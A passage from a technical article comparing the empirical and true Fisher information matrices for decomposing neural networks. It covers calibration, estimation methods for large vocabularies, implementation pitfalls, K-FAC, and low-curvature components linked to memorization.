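At p_y = 0.99, the split discards 99% of the curvature. At p_y = 0.01, the discarded part is large and negative, so what remains is 99 times the actual curvature. The usual split keeps the full curvature, 0.0099, in both cases.

The slope of the outer function multiplies the discarded term. With the usual split, that slope approaches zero as the fit improves, so the discarded term does too. When the outer function is −log p, the slope never gets closer to zero than −1, because a probability cannot exceed one, so a good fit does not make the discarded term negligible. Kunstner and colleagues propose that the definition require an outer function whose slope can reach zero, which would exclude the empirical Fisher.

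### A good fit is not enough

Another defence of the empirical Fisher is that it matches the true Fisher once the model is good. Van de Ven traces one version to Chaudhry and colleagues, who argued that the empirical Fisher should behave much like the true one at a good optimum, because the model's predictive distribution there approaches the true distribution of labels.

Kunstner and colleagues identified two conditions under which the empirical Fisher converges to the true one as the dataset grows. First, some setting of the weights must make the model's probabilities equal the true label probabilities on every input. Second, there must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, for training to find that setting. The empirical Fisher then converges to the true one because the observed labels are as good as random draws from the model.

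High accuracy does not guarantee this. In one experiment they fitted logistic regressions, which compute a linear score and convert it to a probability, like the two-weight network in the background section. They generated 1,000 points from two equally common classes, each a bell-shaped cloud in the plane. Logistic regression can express the true probabilities if both clouds have the same shape, as they did in one dataset. In the others, one cloud was more spread out, or the two clouds leaned in different directions.

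At the minimum of the loss, the empirical Fisher was close to the true Fisher only in the dataset with matching clouds, even though the model was less accurate there (73%) than on the mismatched clouds (at least 85%). Accuracy depends mostly on how far apart the classes are. A model can put nearly every point on the correct side of the boundary and still assign the points the wrong probabilities.

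The same paper gives a regression example that can be worked out by hand. The inputs x follow a standard normal distribution, the targets are x + x²/2 plus noise with a variance of one, and the model is a straight line, ax + b. With unlimited data, the best line has a = 1 and b = 0.5. At that line, the true Fisher is 1 for both the slope and the intercept, but the empirical Fisher is 3.5 for the slope and 1.5 for the intercept. The empirical Fisher is larger for the slope because the line's errors are largest where x is far from zero, which is also where the slope most affects the output.

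Not every misfit does this. If the line had the right form and the noise simply had twice the variance that the model assumes, the empirical Fisher would be 2 for both, which leaves the ranking alone. *Errors change a decomposition when they are larger on the inputs that use some mechanisms than on the inputs that use others.*

A deep network can express almost any label probabilities, so it meets the first requirement, but the same flexibility makes the second harder to meet. Large networks can fit their training labels almost perfectly, and then the individual gradients are close to zero, and so is the empirical Fisher.

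More data reduces only sampling noise. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which studied networks that classify emotions from brain recordings, found that the empirical Fisher approached the true Fisher in direction and size as the sample grew, and that about 500 examples were enough. By the argument above, this convergence should not occur in a model whose probabilities are wrong.

### Far from a minimum

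Early in training, a model's probabilities have little to do with the labels, so there is no reason to expect the empirical and true Fisher to agree. Martens gives a one-weight example that illustrates the effect on training. The loss is θ²/2, its gradient is θ, the true Fisher is 1, and the empirical Fisher is θ². With a step size of 0.1, dividing the gradient by the true Fisher moves the weight from 10 to 9, or from 0.1 to 0.09. Dividing by the empirical Fisher moves it from 10 to 9.99, or from 0.1 to −0.9. Steps using the empirical Fisher are tiny far from the solution and overshoot near it, and Martens shows that this rule does not converge.

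Kunstner and colleagues found similar problems on small real datasets, even after tuning the step size and damping separately for each method. On a regression problem with Boston house prices, updates based on the empirical Fisher sometimes pointed in almost the opposite direction to those based on the true Fisher. On a breast cancer classification problem, the directions were right but the step sizes were poor. On a1a, another classification dataset, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation. Both classification runs started from weights of zero, where every predicted probability is 0.5 and the two matrices are equal, so if anything the comparison favored the empirical Fisher.

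Wu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the bias toward well-fitted examples described in the previous section, which they call the *inversely-scaled projection issue*. An update based on the inverse empirical Fisher moves along each example's own gradient by a distance inversely proportional to the length of that gradient. In symbols, their corrected matrix is

F̃* = Σₙ g(xₙ, yₙ) g(xₙ, yₙ)ᵀ / ‖e_yₙ − p(xₙ)‖²

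To compare updates in networks too large for the full Fisher, Wu and colleagues defined a score for any update Δ:

γ(Δ) = √(ΔᵀFΔ) / |Δᵀ∇L|

The numerator measures how much the update changes the predictions, using the true Fisher F, and the denominator is the first-order change in the loss L. The exact natural gradient has the lowest possible score. Across 15 fine-tuning setups, the empirical Fisher's updates scored worse than the plain gradient for most of training. The final test scores, which include a Fisher estimated from one sampled label per example, show how badly the empirical Fisher can do:

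| Model and training method | Tuned standard optimizer | Plain gradient | Empirical Fisher | Sampled Fisher | Corrected matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, training only an added prompt | 77.1 | 67.4 | 48.1 | 69.7 | 79.3 |
| T5, training small added matrices | 80.1 | 77.3 | 63.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Vision transformer, training small added matrices | 93.9 | 91.3 | 31.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

The three Fisher methods in the table used almost no damping, so a carefully tuned empirical Fisher can do better than the table shows. With well-chosen damping, its updates could score better than the plain gradient, although the best amount of damping varied between tasks and stages of training.

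### Which objections matter for a decomposition

A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, but their eigenvalues are reciprocals. Training with the inverse Fisher therefore takes its largest steps along directions where the Fisher is close to zero, which are also the hardest to estimate, while a decomposition keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues. The objections about step sizes, damping, the starting point and the inversely-scaled projection all depend on the inverse, so they don't apply to a method that only uses the Fisher to find directions.

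The same applies to the sampled Fisher's poor results. Wu and colleagues computed it on batches of 160 examples with one sampled label each, so at most 160 directions had a nonzero eigenvalue. Inverting this estimate introduces bias, even though the estimate itself is unbiased. A decomposition can average over far more inputs and doesn't need the inverse.

The corrected matrix is also less suitable for decomposition than for training. It weights all two-class inputs equally, so an input with p_y = 0.99 counts as much as one with p_y = 0.5. The true Fisher gives the first input about 1/25 of the weight it gives the second.

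The Hessian argument also needs some adjusting, because the Hessian describes the loss, while a decomposition is about what the predictions depend on. Tseng, Sun and De Sa (2025) make the more relevant comparison in *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding*. They study how to round a language model's weights to a few bits while changing its outputs as little as possible, so they try to minimize the KL divergence from the original model. As the background section explained, the curvature of that divergence is the true Fisher, even when the model fits its data badly. They call the empirical Fisher fundamentally different from this curvature.

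Their rounding method, which approximates the true Fisher, reduced the KL divergence by about 30% compared with a standard method that considers only each layer's immediate error. It also outperformed methods based on the empirical Fisher. But it also differs from those methods in how it approximates the matrix and how it rounds, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of the choice of labels.

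The remaining objection, which does not involve the inverse, is that the empirical Fisher nearly vanishes on inputs the model fits well and grows on inputs whose labels contradict the model's predictions. This is a serious problem for a method that ranks directions by eigenvalue. In the regression example, it changed the relative importance of two parameters even at the exact minimum of the loss with unlimited data.

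### The second moment of the training gradients

The empirical Fisher does measure something well defined. Write ḡ for the average of the gradients g(xₙ, yₙ) over the dataset. Then

F̃ = Cov(g) + ḡḡᵀ

so the empirical Fisher is the covariance of the gradients plus the outer product of their average. Statisticians call this sum the non-central second moment. Kunstner and colleagues suggest using that description in place of the name "empirical Fisher", which they call "a fateful historical misnomer".

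The empirical Fisher may often work in practice because it records where gradients are noisy. Training on small batches produces noisy gradients, and the matrix can be used to take smaller steps where the noise is large. Dangel and colleagues likewise suggest that its success in some settings may come from reducing gradient noise and not from measuring curvature. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps a running average of squared gradients. *Fishers for Free?* reuses this average as an estimate of the Fisher's diagonal.

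For a small weight change δ, the true Fisher F gives δᵀFδ, which is about twice the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions and so measures how much the predictions change. The empirical Fisher F̃ gives δᵀF̃δ, the average of (gᵀδ)², which is the squared first-order change in each example's loss. *Less is MoE* (2026), which removes parts of language models to make them smaller, justifies its use of the empirical Fisher in this way. The method uses the matrix to find which parameters affect the loss and does not assume that the matrix is a curvature.

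The empirical Fisher is a reasonable choice for studying how training pushes on a network's parameters, but it uses the gradients of individual examples, which can cancel when averaged. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero, but the empirical Fisher can still be large if different examples have gradients that point in opposite directions.

The true Fisher also contains a good deal of information about which weights training pushes. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, prove that the size of a weight's expected gradient is at most the square root of that weight's diagonal entry in the true Fisher, times a factor that depends on the training method. For supervised fine-tuning, the factor measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the training data. A weight with a small Fisher entry therefore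 gets a small expected gradient unless the two distributions are far apart.

They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, to solve mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. Before training, the 1% of weights with the largest Fisher entries included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients. That is far more than the 1% expected by chance, but it misses more than half of them. Training only the top 0.1% of weights by Fisher entry produced 85% of the improvement from training all of them. However, these results concern single weights, whereas a mechanism is usually a direction across many weights.

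### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. If observed labels follow the model's probabilities, the empirical Fisher matches the true Fisher on average. Calibration is therefore the natural thing to check before using the empirical Fisher.

There is good reason to think that a pretrained language model's predicted probabilities are close to the true frequencies, since the cross-entropy loss is lowest, on average, when the two are equal. A model overshoots those frequencies mainly by memorizing particular labels, which it has little opportunity to do if it sees most of its training text about once. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes pretrained (base) models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks. *Mapping from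 Meaning* (2025) found the base version of Llama 2 well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question.

Tseng and colleagues object that methods based on the empirical Fisher assume training to convergence, which almost never happens with language models. However, agreement between the two Fishers depends on whether the model's probabilities are right, and a model can be calibrated even when its loss is well above the lowest achievable.

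Ordinary calibration is weaker than what a decomposition needs. Suppose a two-class model gives its preferred label a probability of 0.8 on every input. Half the inputs use mechanism D, and there the model is always right. The other half use mechanism E, and there it is right 60% of the time. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. The true Fisher gives both kinds of input a weight of 0.16. The empirical Fisher gives inputs that use D a weight of 0.04 and inputs that use E an average weight of 0.28. The overall average is still 0.16, but E now counts seven times as much as D. *The model has to be calibrated separately on the inputs that use each mechanism, and nobody knows which inputs those are before doing the decomposition.*

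Comparing the average probability the model gives to observed labels with the average it gives to labels sampled from its own predictions is a partial check on the empirical Fisher. If the two averages are equal, the empirical and true Fisher have the same average size at the logits, by the formulas for the diagonal sums in the previous section. If observed labels get lower probability on average, the empirical Fisher is larger. One can run the comparison separately on code, prose, rare words or any other subset of the data, and a gap in one subset is a warning that the empirical Fisher will give that subset the wrong weight.

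### Measurements in language models

Few studies have directly compared the two matrices in language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) compared them for *influence functions*, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's behavior. Influence functions do use the inverse of a Fisher matrix, but methods differ in which Fisher they use. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes two popular methods. TrackStar uses a compressed empirical Fisher, while EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, approximates the true one. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* ran EK-FAC once with each Fisher on a small language model trained on Wikipedia, ranking 500,000 sentences by their influence on how the model handled one point of grammar. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.998, and their top 60,000 sentences overlapped by 97%.

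This close agreement justifies the study's use of the empirical Fisher for ranking sentences, but it is less informative about components. Both rankings combine the same sentence gradients with the same gradient for the grammar question, and differ only in the matrix between them. Two matrices with noticeably different leading eigenvectors could therefore still produce similar rankings.

Most models in use have also gone through *post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant or improves its reasoning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* reports that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration, even when accuracy improves. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that models spread their probability over fewer first tokens with each stage of post-training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on math problems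 with checkable answers raised Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362.

The type of post-training affects both accuracy and calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Both improved accuracy over the base model, GRPO by more, but GRPO left the model overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning produced much better calibration, including on unfamiliar kinds of data.

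These studies measure confidence in answers to tasks, which may differ from calibration on each token of ordinary text. No published study appears to have measured the gap between the two Fishers in one model before and after post-training. The calibration results suggest that this gap grows, especially after reinforcement learning, because an overconfident model makes more confident errors, which the empirical Fisher weights most heavily.

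Using text that the post-trained model generated avoids the mismatch. If the model samples each token from its unaltered predictive distribution, the observed labels follow that distribution, so the empirical formula gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher on that text. But this also changes the inputs, so the average may miss mechanisms that the model uses only when processing other people's writing.

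## Computing the true Fisher when there are many possible labels

The true Fisher averages over every label the model might predict, which for a language model means every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Computing each label's gradient takes one *backward pass*, which works back through the network to find how a single number, such as that label's log-probability, changes with each weight. The number of backward passes is therefore a good measure of the compute required.

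### The exact sum

The exact calculation evaluates the sum in the per-input Fisher F(x) directly, with one backward pass for each of the C labels. This has no bias, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of one million positions would take 50 billion backward passes. Small classifiers also require many passes. Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, computed exact diagonals for 8,192 inputs, which takes 819,200 backward passes with 100 classes, and considers the exact calculation impractical for a full dataset.

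One way to reduce computation is to use fewer inputs. In the elastic weight consolidation experiments on Split CIFAR-10, van de Ven found that computing the exact Fisher on 500 inputs raised total training time from 627 to 668 seconds. Sampling one label for every input raised it to 817 seconds, and accuracy was no better (83.77%, against 84.57% for the exact version). Van de Ven therefore recommends reducing the number of inputs before approximating the sum over labels. But those tasks had only two classes each, and with 50,000 tokens as possible labels, computing the exact Fisher on 500 inputs would take 25 million backward passes.

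Another way is to shrink the set of labels. For a sentiment task, Matena and Raffel kept only the logits of the tokens for "Negative" and "Positive" and turned them into two probabilities. The sum over labels then takes little compute, but it gives the exact Fisher for this two-label output rather than for the full vocabulary. A mechanism that affects only the logits of other tokens therefore gets a sensitivity of zero.

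The exact sensitivity to one given direction δ is much cheaper than the whole matrix. Let u = Jδ, which lists how fast each logit changes along δ. Then

δᵀF(x)δ = Σ_c p_c u_c² − (Σ_c p_c u_c)²

This is the variance of u under the model's predictions. Forward-mode differentiation, which follows a change in the weights forward to the outputs, computes all C entries of u in one pass. So we can check a candidate component exactly even when we can't compute the full matrix.

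### Sampling labels from the model

The usual approximation is the Monte Carlo estimate, here with S sampled labels ŷ₁ to ŷ_S:

F̂(x) = (1/S) Σ_s g(x, ŷ_s) g(x, ŷ_s)ᵀ

The estimate is unbiased for any S and takes S backward passes. With one label per input, it takes as much compute as calculating the empirical Fisher from scratch, and van de Ven measured 817 seconds for both.

Suppose a language model continues "She took the dog to the" with "vet" (probability 0.7), "park" (0.2), "beach" (0.08) or "groomer" (0.02), and that the logit gradients are again orthogonal unit vectors. One mechanism moves probability between "vet" and "park", and another moves it between "beach" and "groomer". The table shows the sensitivity to a unit step along each mechanism, measured with a single sampled label.

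| Sampled label | Chance | Vet against park | Beach against groomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vet" | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| "park" | 0.20 | 1.125 | 0.002 |
| "beach" | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.442 |
| "groomer" | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.562 |
| Average over draws | – | 0.325 | 0.048 |

The averages equal the true Fisher's values, but no single draw is close to them. In nine draws out of ten, the second mechanism appears to have less than 4% of its real sensitivity. The true matrix also has three directions with nonzero eigenvalues (0.332, 0.106 and 0.025), while each draw has only one.

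This is tolerable for an average over a dataset. Over 10,000 inputs with predictions like these, the standard errors are 1.2% for the first mechanism and 2.9% for the second. Eigenvalues need somewhat more data, because the largest eigenvalue of a noisy matrix is too high on average. For a single draw, it averages 0.46, while the true value is 0.33.

A method that factors one matrix per input has no such average, so a component's coefficient on an input depends partly on which label was drawn. Drawing more labels reduces this dependence slowly, and with 16 labels there is still a 19% chance of drawing neither "beach" nor "groomer". Scaling each matrix to the same norm also biases the average over draws, as in the drinks example. Here it raises the ratio between the two mechanisms' sensitivities from 6.7 to about 20.

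### Where the noise comes from

Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, derive how much the estimated diagonal entries vary. For N inputs with S sampled labels each, the variance of the i-th entry is

(1/N) Var_x[Fᵢᵢ(x)] + (1/(NS)) E_x[Vᵢ(x)]

The first term comes from the choice of inputs, and Vᵢ(x) is the variance from sampling one label for input x. More inputs reduce both terms, but more labels per input reduce only the second. With a fixed number of backward passes, it is therefore best to estimate an averaged Fisher by sampling one label per input and using as many inputs as possible. Sampling several labels per input is worthwhile when inputs are scarce or when the matrices for individual inputs matter.

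For classifiers, Soen and Sun bound the label variance by a quantity that goes to zero as the model becomes certain. The true Fisher goes to zero as well, however, and the noise shrinks more slowly than the Fisher does. With two classes, the standard deviation of a one-label estimate, divided by the true value, is

|1 − 2p| / √(p(1 − p))

This is zero at p = 0.5, where both labels give the same outer product, and 9.8 at p = 0.99. Inputs on which the model is confident add little noise to an unscaled average, but their individual matrices are the least reliable.

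Soen and Sun also study a second estimator, which uses minus the second derivative of the sampled label's log-probability. In a four-layer network trained to recognize handwritten digits, it was noisier than the squared gradient in the first three layers. It had no label noise in the last layer, because the logits are linear in that layer's weights and the remaining curvature is the same for every label, so the last layer's Fisher needs no sampling. In other layers, this estimator is a poor choice for decomposition because it can give negative sensitivities, requires second derivatives that take a lot of compute, and does not work for ReLU networks.

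### Keeping only the most probable labels

A different shortcut is to compute gradients for the k most probable labels and ignore the rest. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, do this to find directions in a network's activations, not its weights, that affect predictions more when a text's meaning changes than when only its wording does. If T is the set of labels kept and m is their total probability, their estimate is

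F̂(x) = (1/m) Σ_{y∈T} p_θ(y|x) g(x, y) g(x, y)ᵀ

It takes k backward passes and has no random noise, but it is biased. Tanvir and Zhong note that the error depends on the size of the omitted gradients as well as on the omitted probability, and unlikely labels have large gradients. In the dog example, "beach" and "groomer" have 10% of the probability but supply 30% of the sum of the true matrix's diagonal entries. Keeping only "vet" and "park" gives 0.347 for the first mechanism, close to the true value of 0.325, but it gives 0.002 for the second, where the true value is 0.048. Adding more inputs like this one does not remove the bias, because the same labels are missing every time.

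In their stability tests, Tanvir and Zhong kept eight tokens (k = 8) and re-estimated the directions from new samples of related sentences. In 58 of 63 comparisons across seven language models, the results were more consistent than those of a method based on the covariance of activations. This is weak evidence about the effect of truncation, because truncation could bias every run in the same way without making the results less consistent. Tanvir and Zhong recommend testing how much the results depend on k but report no such test.

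### Mixing all the labels

Random projection includes every label but combines many of them in each gradient. Matena and Raffel multiply each log-probability by the square root of the label's probability, form a few random combinations of the results, and take one gradient per combination. A simple version uses random signs ε_ry, each +1 or −1 with equal chance:

h_r(x) = Σ_y ε_ry √p_θ(y|x) log p_θ(y|x)

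F̂(x) = (1/R) Σ_r ∇h_r(x) ∇h_r(x)ᵀ

The program has to treat √p_θ(y|x) as a constant when it differentiates. Each outer product then contains the terms p_θ(y|x) g gᵀ that make up the Fisher, plus cross-terms between different labels. The cross-terms have random signs, so they average to zero and the estimate is unbiased. Computing the estimate takes R backward passes, regardless of vocabulary size. Matena and Raffel used 8 combinations for a task with 151 labels and 16 for a full vocabulary.

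The method gives at most R directions per input, and the cross-terms leave some noise, but it does not depend on drawing a rare label. The next table compares the methods on the dog example with two backward passes each. The figures after ± are standard deviations for a single input.

| Method | Vet against park | Beach against groomer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum (four passes) | 0.325 | 0.048 |
| Two sampled labels | 0.325 ± 0.283 | 0.048 ± 0.099 |
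| Two most probable labels | 0.347 | 0.002 |
| Two random combinations | 0.325 ± 0.217 | 0.048 ± 0.031 |

For the rarer mechanism, random combinations are less than a third as noisy as sampled labels, so they are better for factoring one matrix per input. However, Matena and Raffel found that sampling labels gave similar results on most of their measures.

Sun extends the mixing across inputs by summing the randomly signed terms for a whole batch and running one backward pass on the total. The estimate is still unbiased, and the standard deviation of each diagonal entry is at most √2 times the entry's true value. Averaging over more batches reduces the standard deviation. In tests on six combinations of model and dataset, with 2 to 100 classes, the average relative error was between 0.11 and 0.22, while the empirical Fisher's error ranged from 0.17 to 56.8.

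The largest of those errors may not be due to the labels alone. Sun compares only methods that need one backward pass per batch, and leaves out sampled labels because they need one per input. The empirical Fisher normally needs one per input too, so this baseline may square the gradients after summing them over the batch, which is a separate mistake.

Sun also derives deterministic bounds. Keeping only the leading eigenvectors of diag(p) − ppᵀ for each input never overestimates the Fisher, and the error is small if the remaining labels have little probability. With one eigenvector, the relative error was 0.05 and 0.11 on two fine-tuned language classifiers, but 0.97 and 0.98 on image models with 100 classes and an untrained output layer. Another bound applies when a single fixed label is used, as in the empirical Fisher. In the dog example, it implies that at least one label gives a matrix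 whose error at the logits is at least 1.16 in Frobenius norm, while the true matrix has a norm of 0.35.

Sun's single-pass estimator suits methods that need only the diagonal. It is less suitable for finding eigenvectors, because each batch supplies one direction, so 128 batches give at most 128 directions. It also cannot provide a separate matrix for each input in a batch.

### Mistakes that change the matrix without an error message

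Several common mistakes still produce a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so the output looks normal.

The most common mistake is to take the gradient of the training loss, which uses the observed labels, and call the result the Fisher. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) averages squared gradients over recorded input-label pairs, calls this the diagonal Fisher, and mentions the empirical Fisher as an alternative. Kunstner and colleagues include elastic weight consolidation and K-FAC in their list of rebuilt algorithms. *Parameter space representations*, part of the documentation for the NNGeometry software library, avoids the confusion by listing the "Gradient 2nd moment" separately from the Fisher.

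A simple check is to shuffle the recorded labels and run the program again with the same random seed. The true Fisher stays exactly the same because it doesn't use those labels.

Averaging the gradients themselves also checks whether the labels were drawn from the model. If they were, the average should be near zero, and with N independent draws, N times its squared length should roughly equal the average squared length of the individual gradients. If the labels come from somewhere else, N times the squared length of the average usually grows in proportion to N. The check should use held-out data, or many draws for one input, because at a minimum of the training loss the observed labels also give an average gradient near zero on the training data.

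Taking the most likely label instead of sampling is another mistake. It gives the predicted-class gradient, and in the dog example it shrinks the sum of the diagonal entries from 0.463 to 0.137. Text-generation software can cause a milder version of this error if its settings favor likely tokens or exclude unlikely ones. You can check by counting how often the sampled label is the model's top choice. The share should match the average probability of the top choice, which is 70% for inputs like this one.

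Squaring a batch's average gradient, instead of averaging the squared gradients of its inputs, causes a different problem. Van de Ven traces this to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library whose batch operations return only the combined gradient, and found it in two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL. With observed labels and random batches of B inputs, the result is on average

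Cov(g)/B + ḡḡᵀ

instead of Cov(g) + ḡḡᵀ. If the average gradient ḡ is not close to zero, this one direction can dominate the matrix. In van de Ven's tests, which computed the Fisher after training on each task, the batched version reached 83.38% on Split CIFAR-10, about the same as the proper empirical Fisher. By then ḡ was probably small, so most of the difference was in overall size, which tuning can correct.

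Squaring the batch-averaged gradient is much less harmful when labels are sampled independently from the model. The cross-terms between inputs then average to zero, so multiplying the square by the batch size B gives an unbiased but noisier estimate of the true Fisher. Sun's estimator relies on the same cancellation. This can be checked by changing the batch size, which should change the result only by random noise.

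Another possible mistake with random projection is to let the program differentiate √p_θ(y|x) as well. This multiplies each label's contribution by (1 + ½ log p)². For "park", the second most likely label, the probability is 0.2 and the factor is 0.04, so its contribution almost disappears. Comparing the estimate with the exact sum on a task with few labels reveals this error.

One way to check any of these methods is to move the weights by a small step δ along a few of the leading eigenvectors, measure the average KL divergence from the original predictions, and compare it with ½δᵀF̂δ. The check should use new inputs, because an eigenvector computed from noisy gradients partly fits the noise and so looks more important on the inputs used to compute it than on others.

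## Components from the averaged matrix: curvature eigenvectors and memorization

Computing the eigenvectors of the averaged Fisher directly is impractical for even a single layer of a large network. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, so its Fisher has nearly two thousand trillion entries. K-FAC replaces that matrix with two smaller ones, which together have 137 million entries.

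### How K-FAC factors a layer's Fisher

Suppose a layer with weight matrix W and input vector a computes s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to s. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the matrix gaᵀ, so each weight's gradient is the input it multiplies times the entry of g for the output it feeds.

The *Kronecker product* X ⊗ Y replaces every entry of X with that entry times the whole of Y. With the weights listed column by column, the layer's gradient is a ⊗ g, and its outer product with itself is aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ. The layer's Fisher is the average of these products. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) replace the average of the products with the product of the averages:

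E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ G

A is the input covariance and G is the output-gradient covariance, although neither has its mean subtracted. Getting components from them takes five steps:

1. Run the network on a sample of data, store the layer's inputs, and average their outer products to get A.
2. Choose labels and compute the gradient of the log-probability at the logits.
3. Pass that gradient back to the layer's outputs, and average the outer products to get G.
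4. Find the eigenvectors uᵢ of A, with eigenvalues αᵢ, and the eigenvectors vⱼ of G, with eigenvalues γⱼ.
5. Pair every uᵢ with every vⱼ. Each pair gives a component vⱼuᵢᵀ, whose eigenvalue is αᵢγⱼ.

Each component vⱼuᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix with the same shape as W. It responds to one pattern in the input, uᵢ, and adds one pattern to the output, vⱼ. W is the sum of these components, each multiplied by its coefficient vⱼᵀWuᵢ. Setting a coefficient to zero removes its component from the network.

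### The labels affect only G

Labels first enter in step 2, so A doesn't depend on them. Dangel and colleagues show that the versions of K-FAC differ only in the vectors they pass back from the logits. The exact true Fisher version passes back one vector per class, and for a softmax these are the columns of diag(√p) − p√pᵀ. The sampled version usually passes back one gradient per input, for a label drawn from the model, while the empirical version uses the gradient for the observed label.

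curvlinops, a software library for curvature matrices, offers these three choices as settings. A fourth setting replaces G with the identity matrix, so the components depend only on the layer's inputs and no labels are necessary.

A label that contradicts the model's prediction increases the weight of both aaᵀ and ggᵀ for that input in the exact Fisher, but only the weight of ggᵀ in K-FAC. The choice of labels can therefore change the output patterns and the order of the components in K-FAC, but not the input patterns.

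### What the factorization assumes

Replacing the average of products with a product of averages assumes that the layer's input activity is statistically independent of its output gradients. Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation and doubt that it becomes exact under any realistic assumptions. Dangel and colleagues list the cases where it is exact, such as a dataset with one input, or gradients that are the same for every input.

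Separate mechanisms violate the assumption, because each one links particular input patterns to particular output patterns. Suppose 90% of inputs use a mechanism that reads u₁ and writes v₁, and the model gives their observed labels a probability of 0.99. The other 10% use a mechanism that reads u₂ and writes v₂, and their observed labels have a probability of 0.01. With two classes and orthogonal unit vectors, the eigenvalues are:

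| Component | True Fisher, exact | True Fisher, K-FAC | Empirical Fisher, exact | Empirical Fisher, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads u₁, writes v₁ | 0.0089 | 0.0080 | 0.00009 | 0.00008 |
| Reads u₁, writes v₂ | 0 | 0.00089 | 0 | 0.088 |
| Reads u₂, writes v₁ | 0 | 0.00089 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| Reads u₂, writes v₂ | 0.00099 | 0.00010 | 0.098 | 0.0098 |

The two middle rows pair the input of one mechanism with the output of the other, and no input uses either combination. K-FAC ranks both above the second real mechanism with the true Fisher, and ranks one of them first with the empirical Fisher. EK-FAC would give both a sensitivity of zero, because it keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the sensitivity along each one directly.

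The table also shows that K-FAC underestimates the eigenvalues of rare mechanisms. If a share f of inputs uses a mechanism, and nothing else uses its input and output patterns, its K-FAC eigenvalue is proportional to f² instead of f. For a mechanism used by one input in a thousand, the K-FAC eigenvalue is a thousand times too small. The effect should be weaker in real networks, where patterns overlap, but K-FAC still underestimates the eigenvalue.

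Martens and Grosse found the approximation fairly accurate in a small network trained on handwritten digits, where it captured the coarse structure of the Fisher. They also show that the error is zero if the activities and gradients are jointly Gaussian. If a mechanism is inactive on most inputs and strongly active on a few, its activities and gradients are far from Gaussian. The approximation is therefore probably worst for these mechanisms, which are also the hardest to find.

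The most common form of K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers. Each component belongs to a single weight matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers has to appear as several components.

### Why memorized content has low average curvature

A network may store a memorized example in directions that few other inputs use. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, by Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), explains that directions shared by many inputs add up in the average, while a direction that only one example uses shrinks in proportion to the size of the dataset.

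For example, suppose a dataset has a million inputs, each with a sensitivity of 1 to a shared direction. One input, a memorized passage, also has a sensitivity of 1,000 to a second direction, to which no other input is sensitive. The average sensitivity is 1 for the shared direction and 0.001 for the second, so the second direction is one of the flattest for the dataset even though it is by far the sharpest for that passage.

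Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of single examples largely cancel in the average. "Dilute" would be more accurate, because per-input Fishers have no negative eigenvalues and so cannot cancel each other. The distinction matters if memorized examples share directions, because shared directions are diluted less. If 500 examples in a dataset of 50,000 depend on the same direction, averaging reduces its sensitivity by a factor of 100, compared with 50,000 for a direction that only one example depends on.

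The evidence that memorized examples are individually sharp is less direct than it looks. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, found that the curvature of the loss around an image, averaged over training, is a good measure of how far a network has memorized it. But as Merullo and colleagues note, that curvature is with respect to the input, not the weights. The average also includes the period before the network had fitted the image.

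The low curvature may have a second cause. A model usually assigns high probability to each token of a passage it can recite, and even the true Fisher gives little weight to confident predictions. Some of the flatness of memorized directions may therefore come from the model's confidence rather than from how rarely it uses them.

### Removing low-curvature components from trained models

Merullo and colleagues tested the idea on the open language model OLMo-2 7B and on vision transformers. They computed K-FAC for the language model from about 20 million tokens. They then measured each component's response to text as the length of the vector it produces when multiplied by the layer's input.

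In layer 22, the half of the components with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to clean text. The 10% of components with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to clean text. Both differences are in the predicted direction but modest. Both groups respond to both kinds of text, so the low-curvature half is not a separate store of memories.

They then edited the model in layers 23 to 25. They ranked the components of two weight matrices per layer by eigenvalue, kept the top components that together made up 60% of the eigenvalue total, and set the rest to zero. They tested the edited model on passages from its training data and a separate set of historical quotes, both of which the unedited model recites almost perfectly.

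They compared this edit with two others. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) also splits a weight matrix into rank-one parts, but orders them by size, without using data or gradients. Balanced Subnet (BSN) uses a list of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

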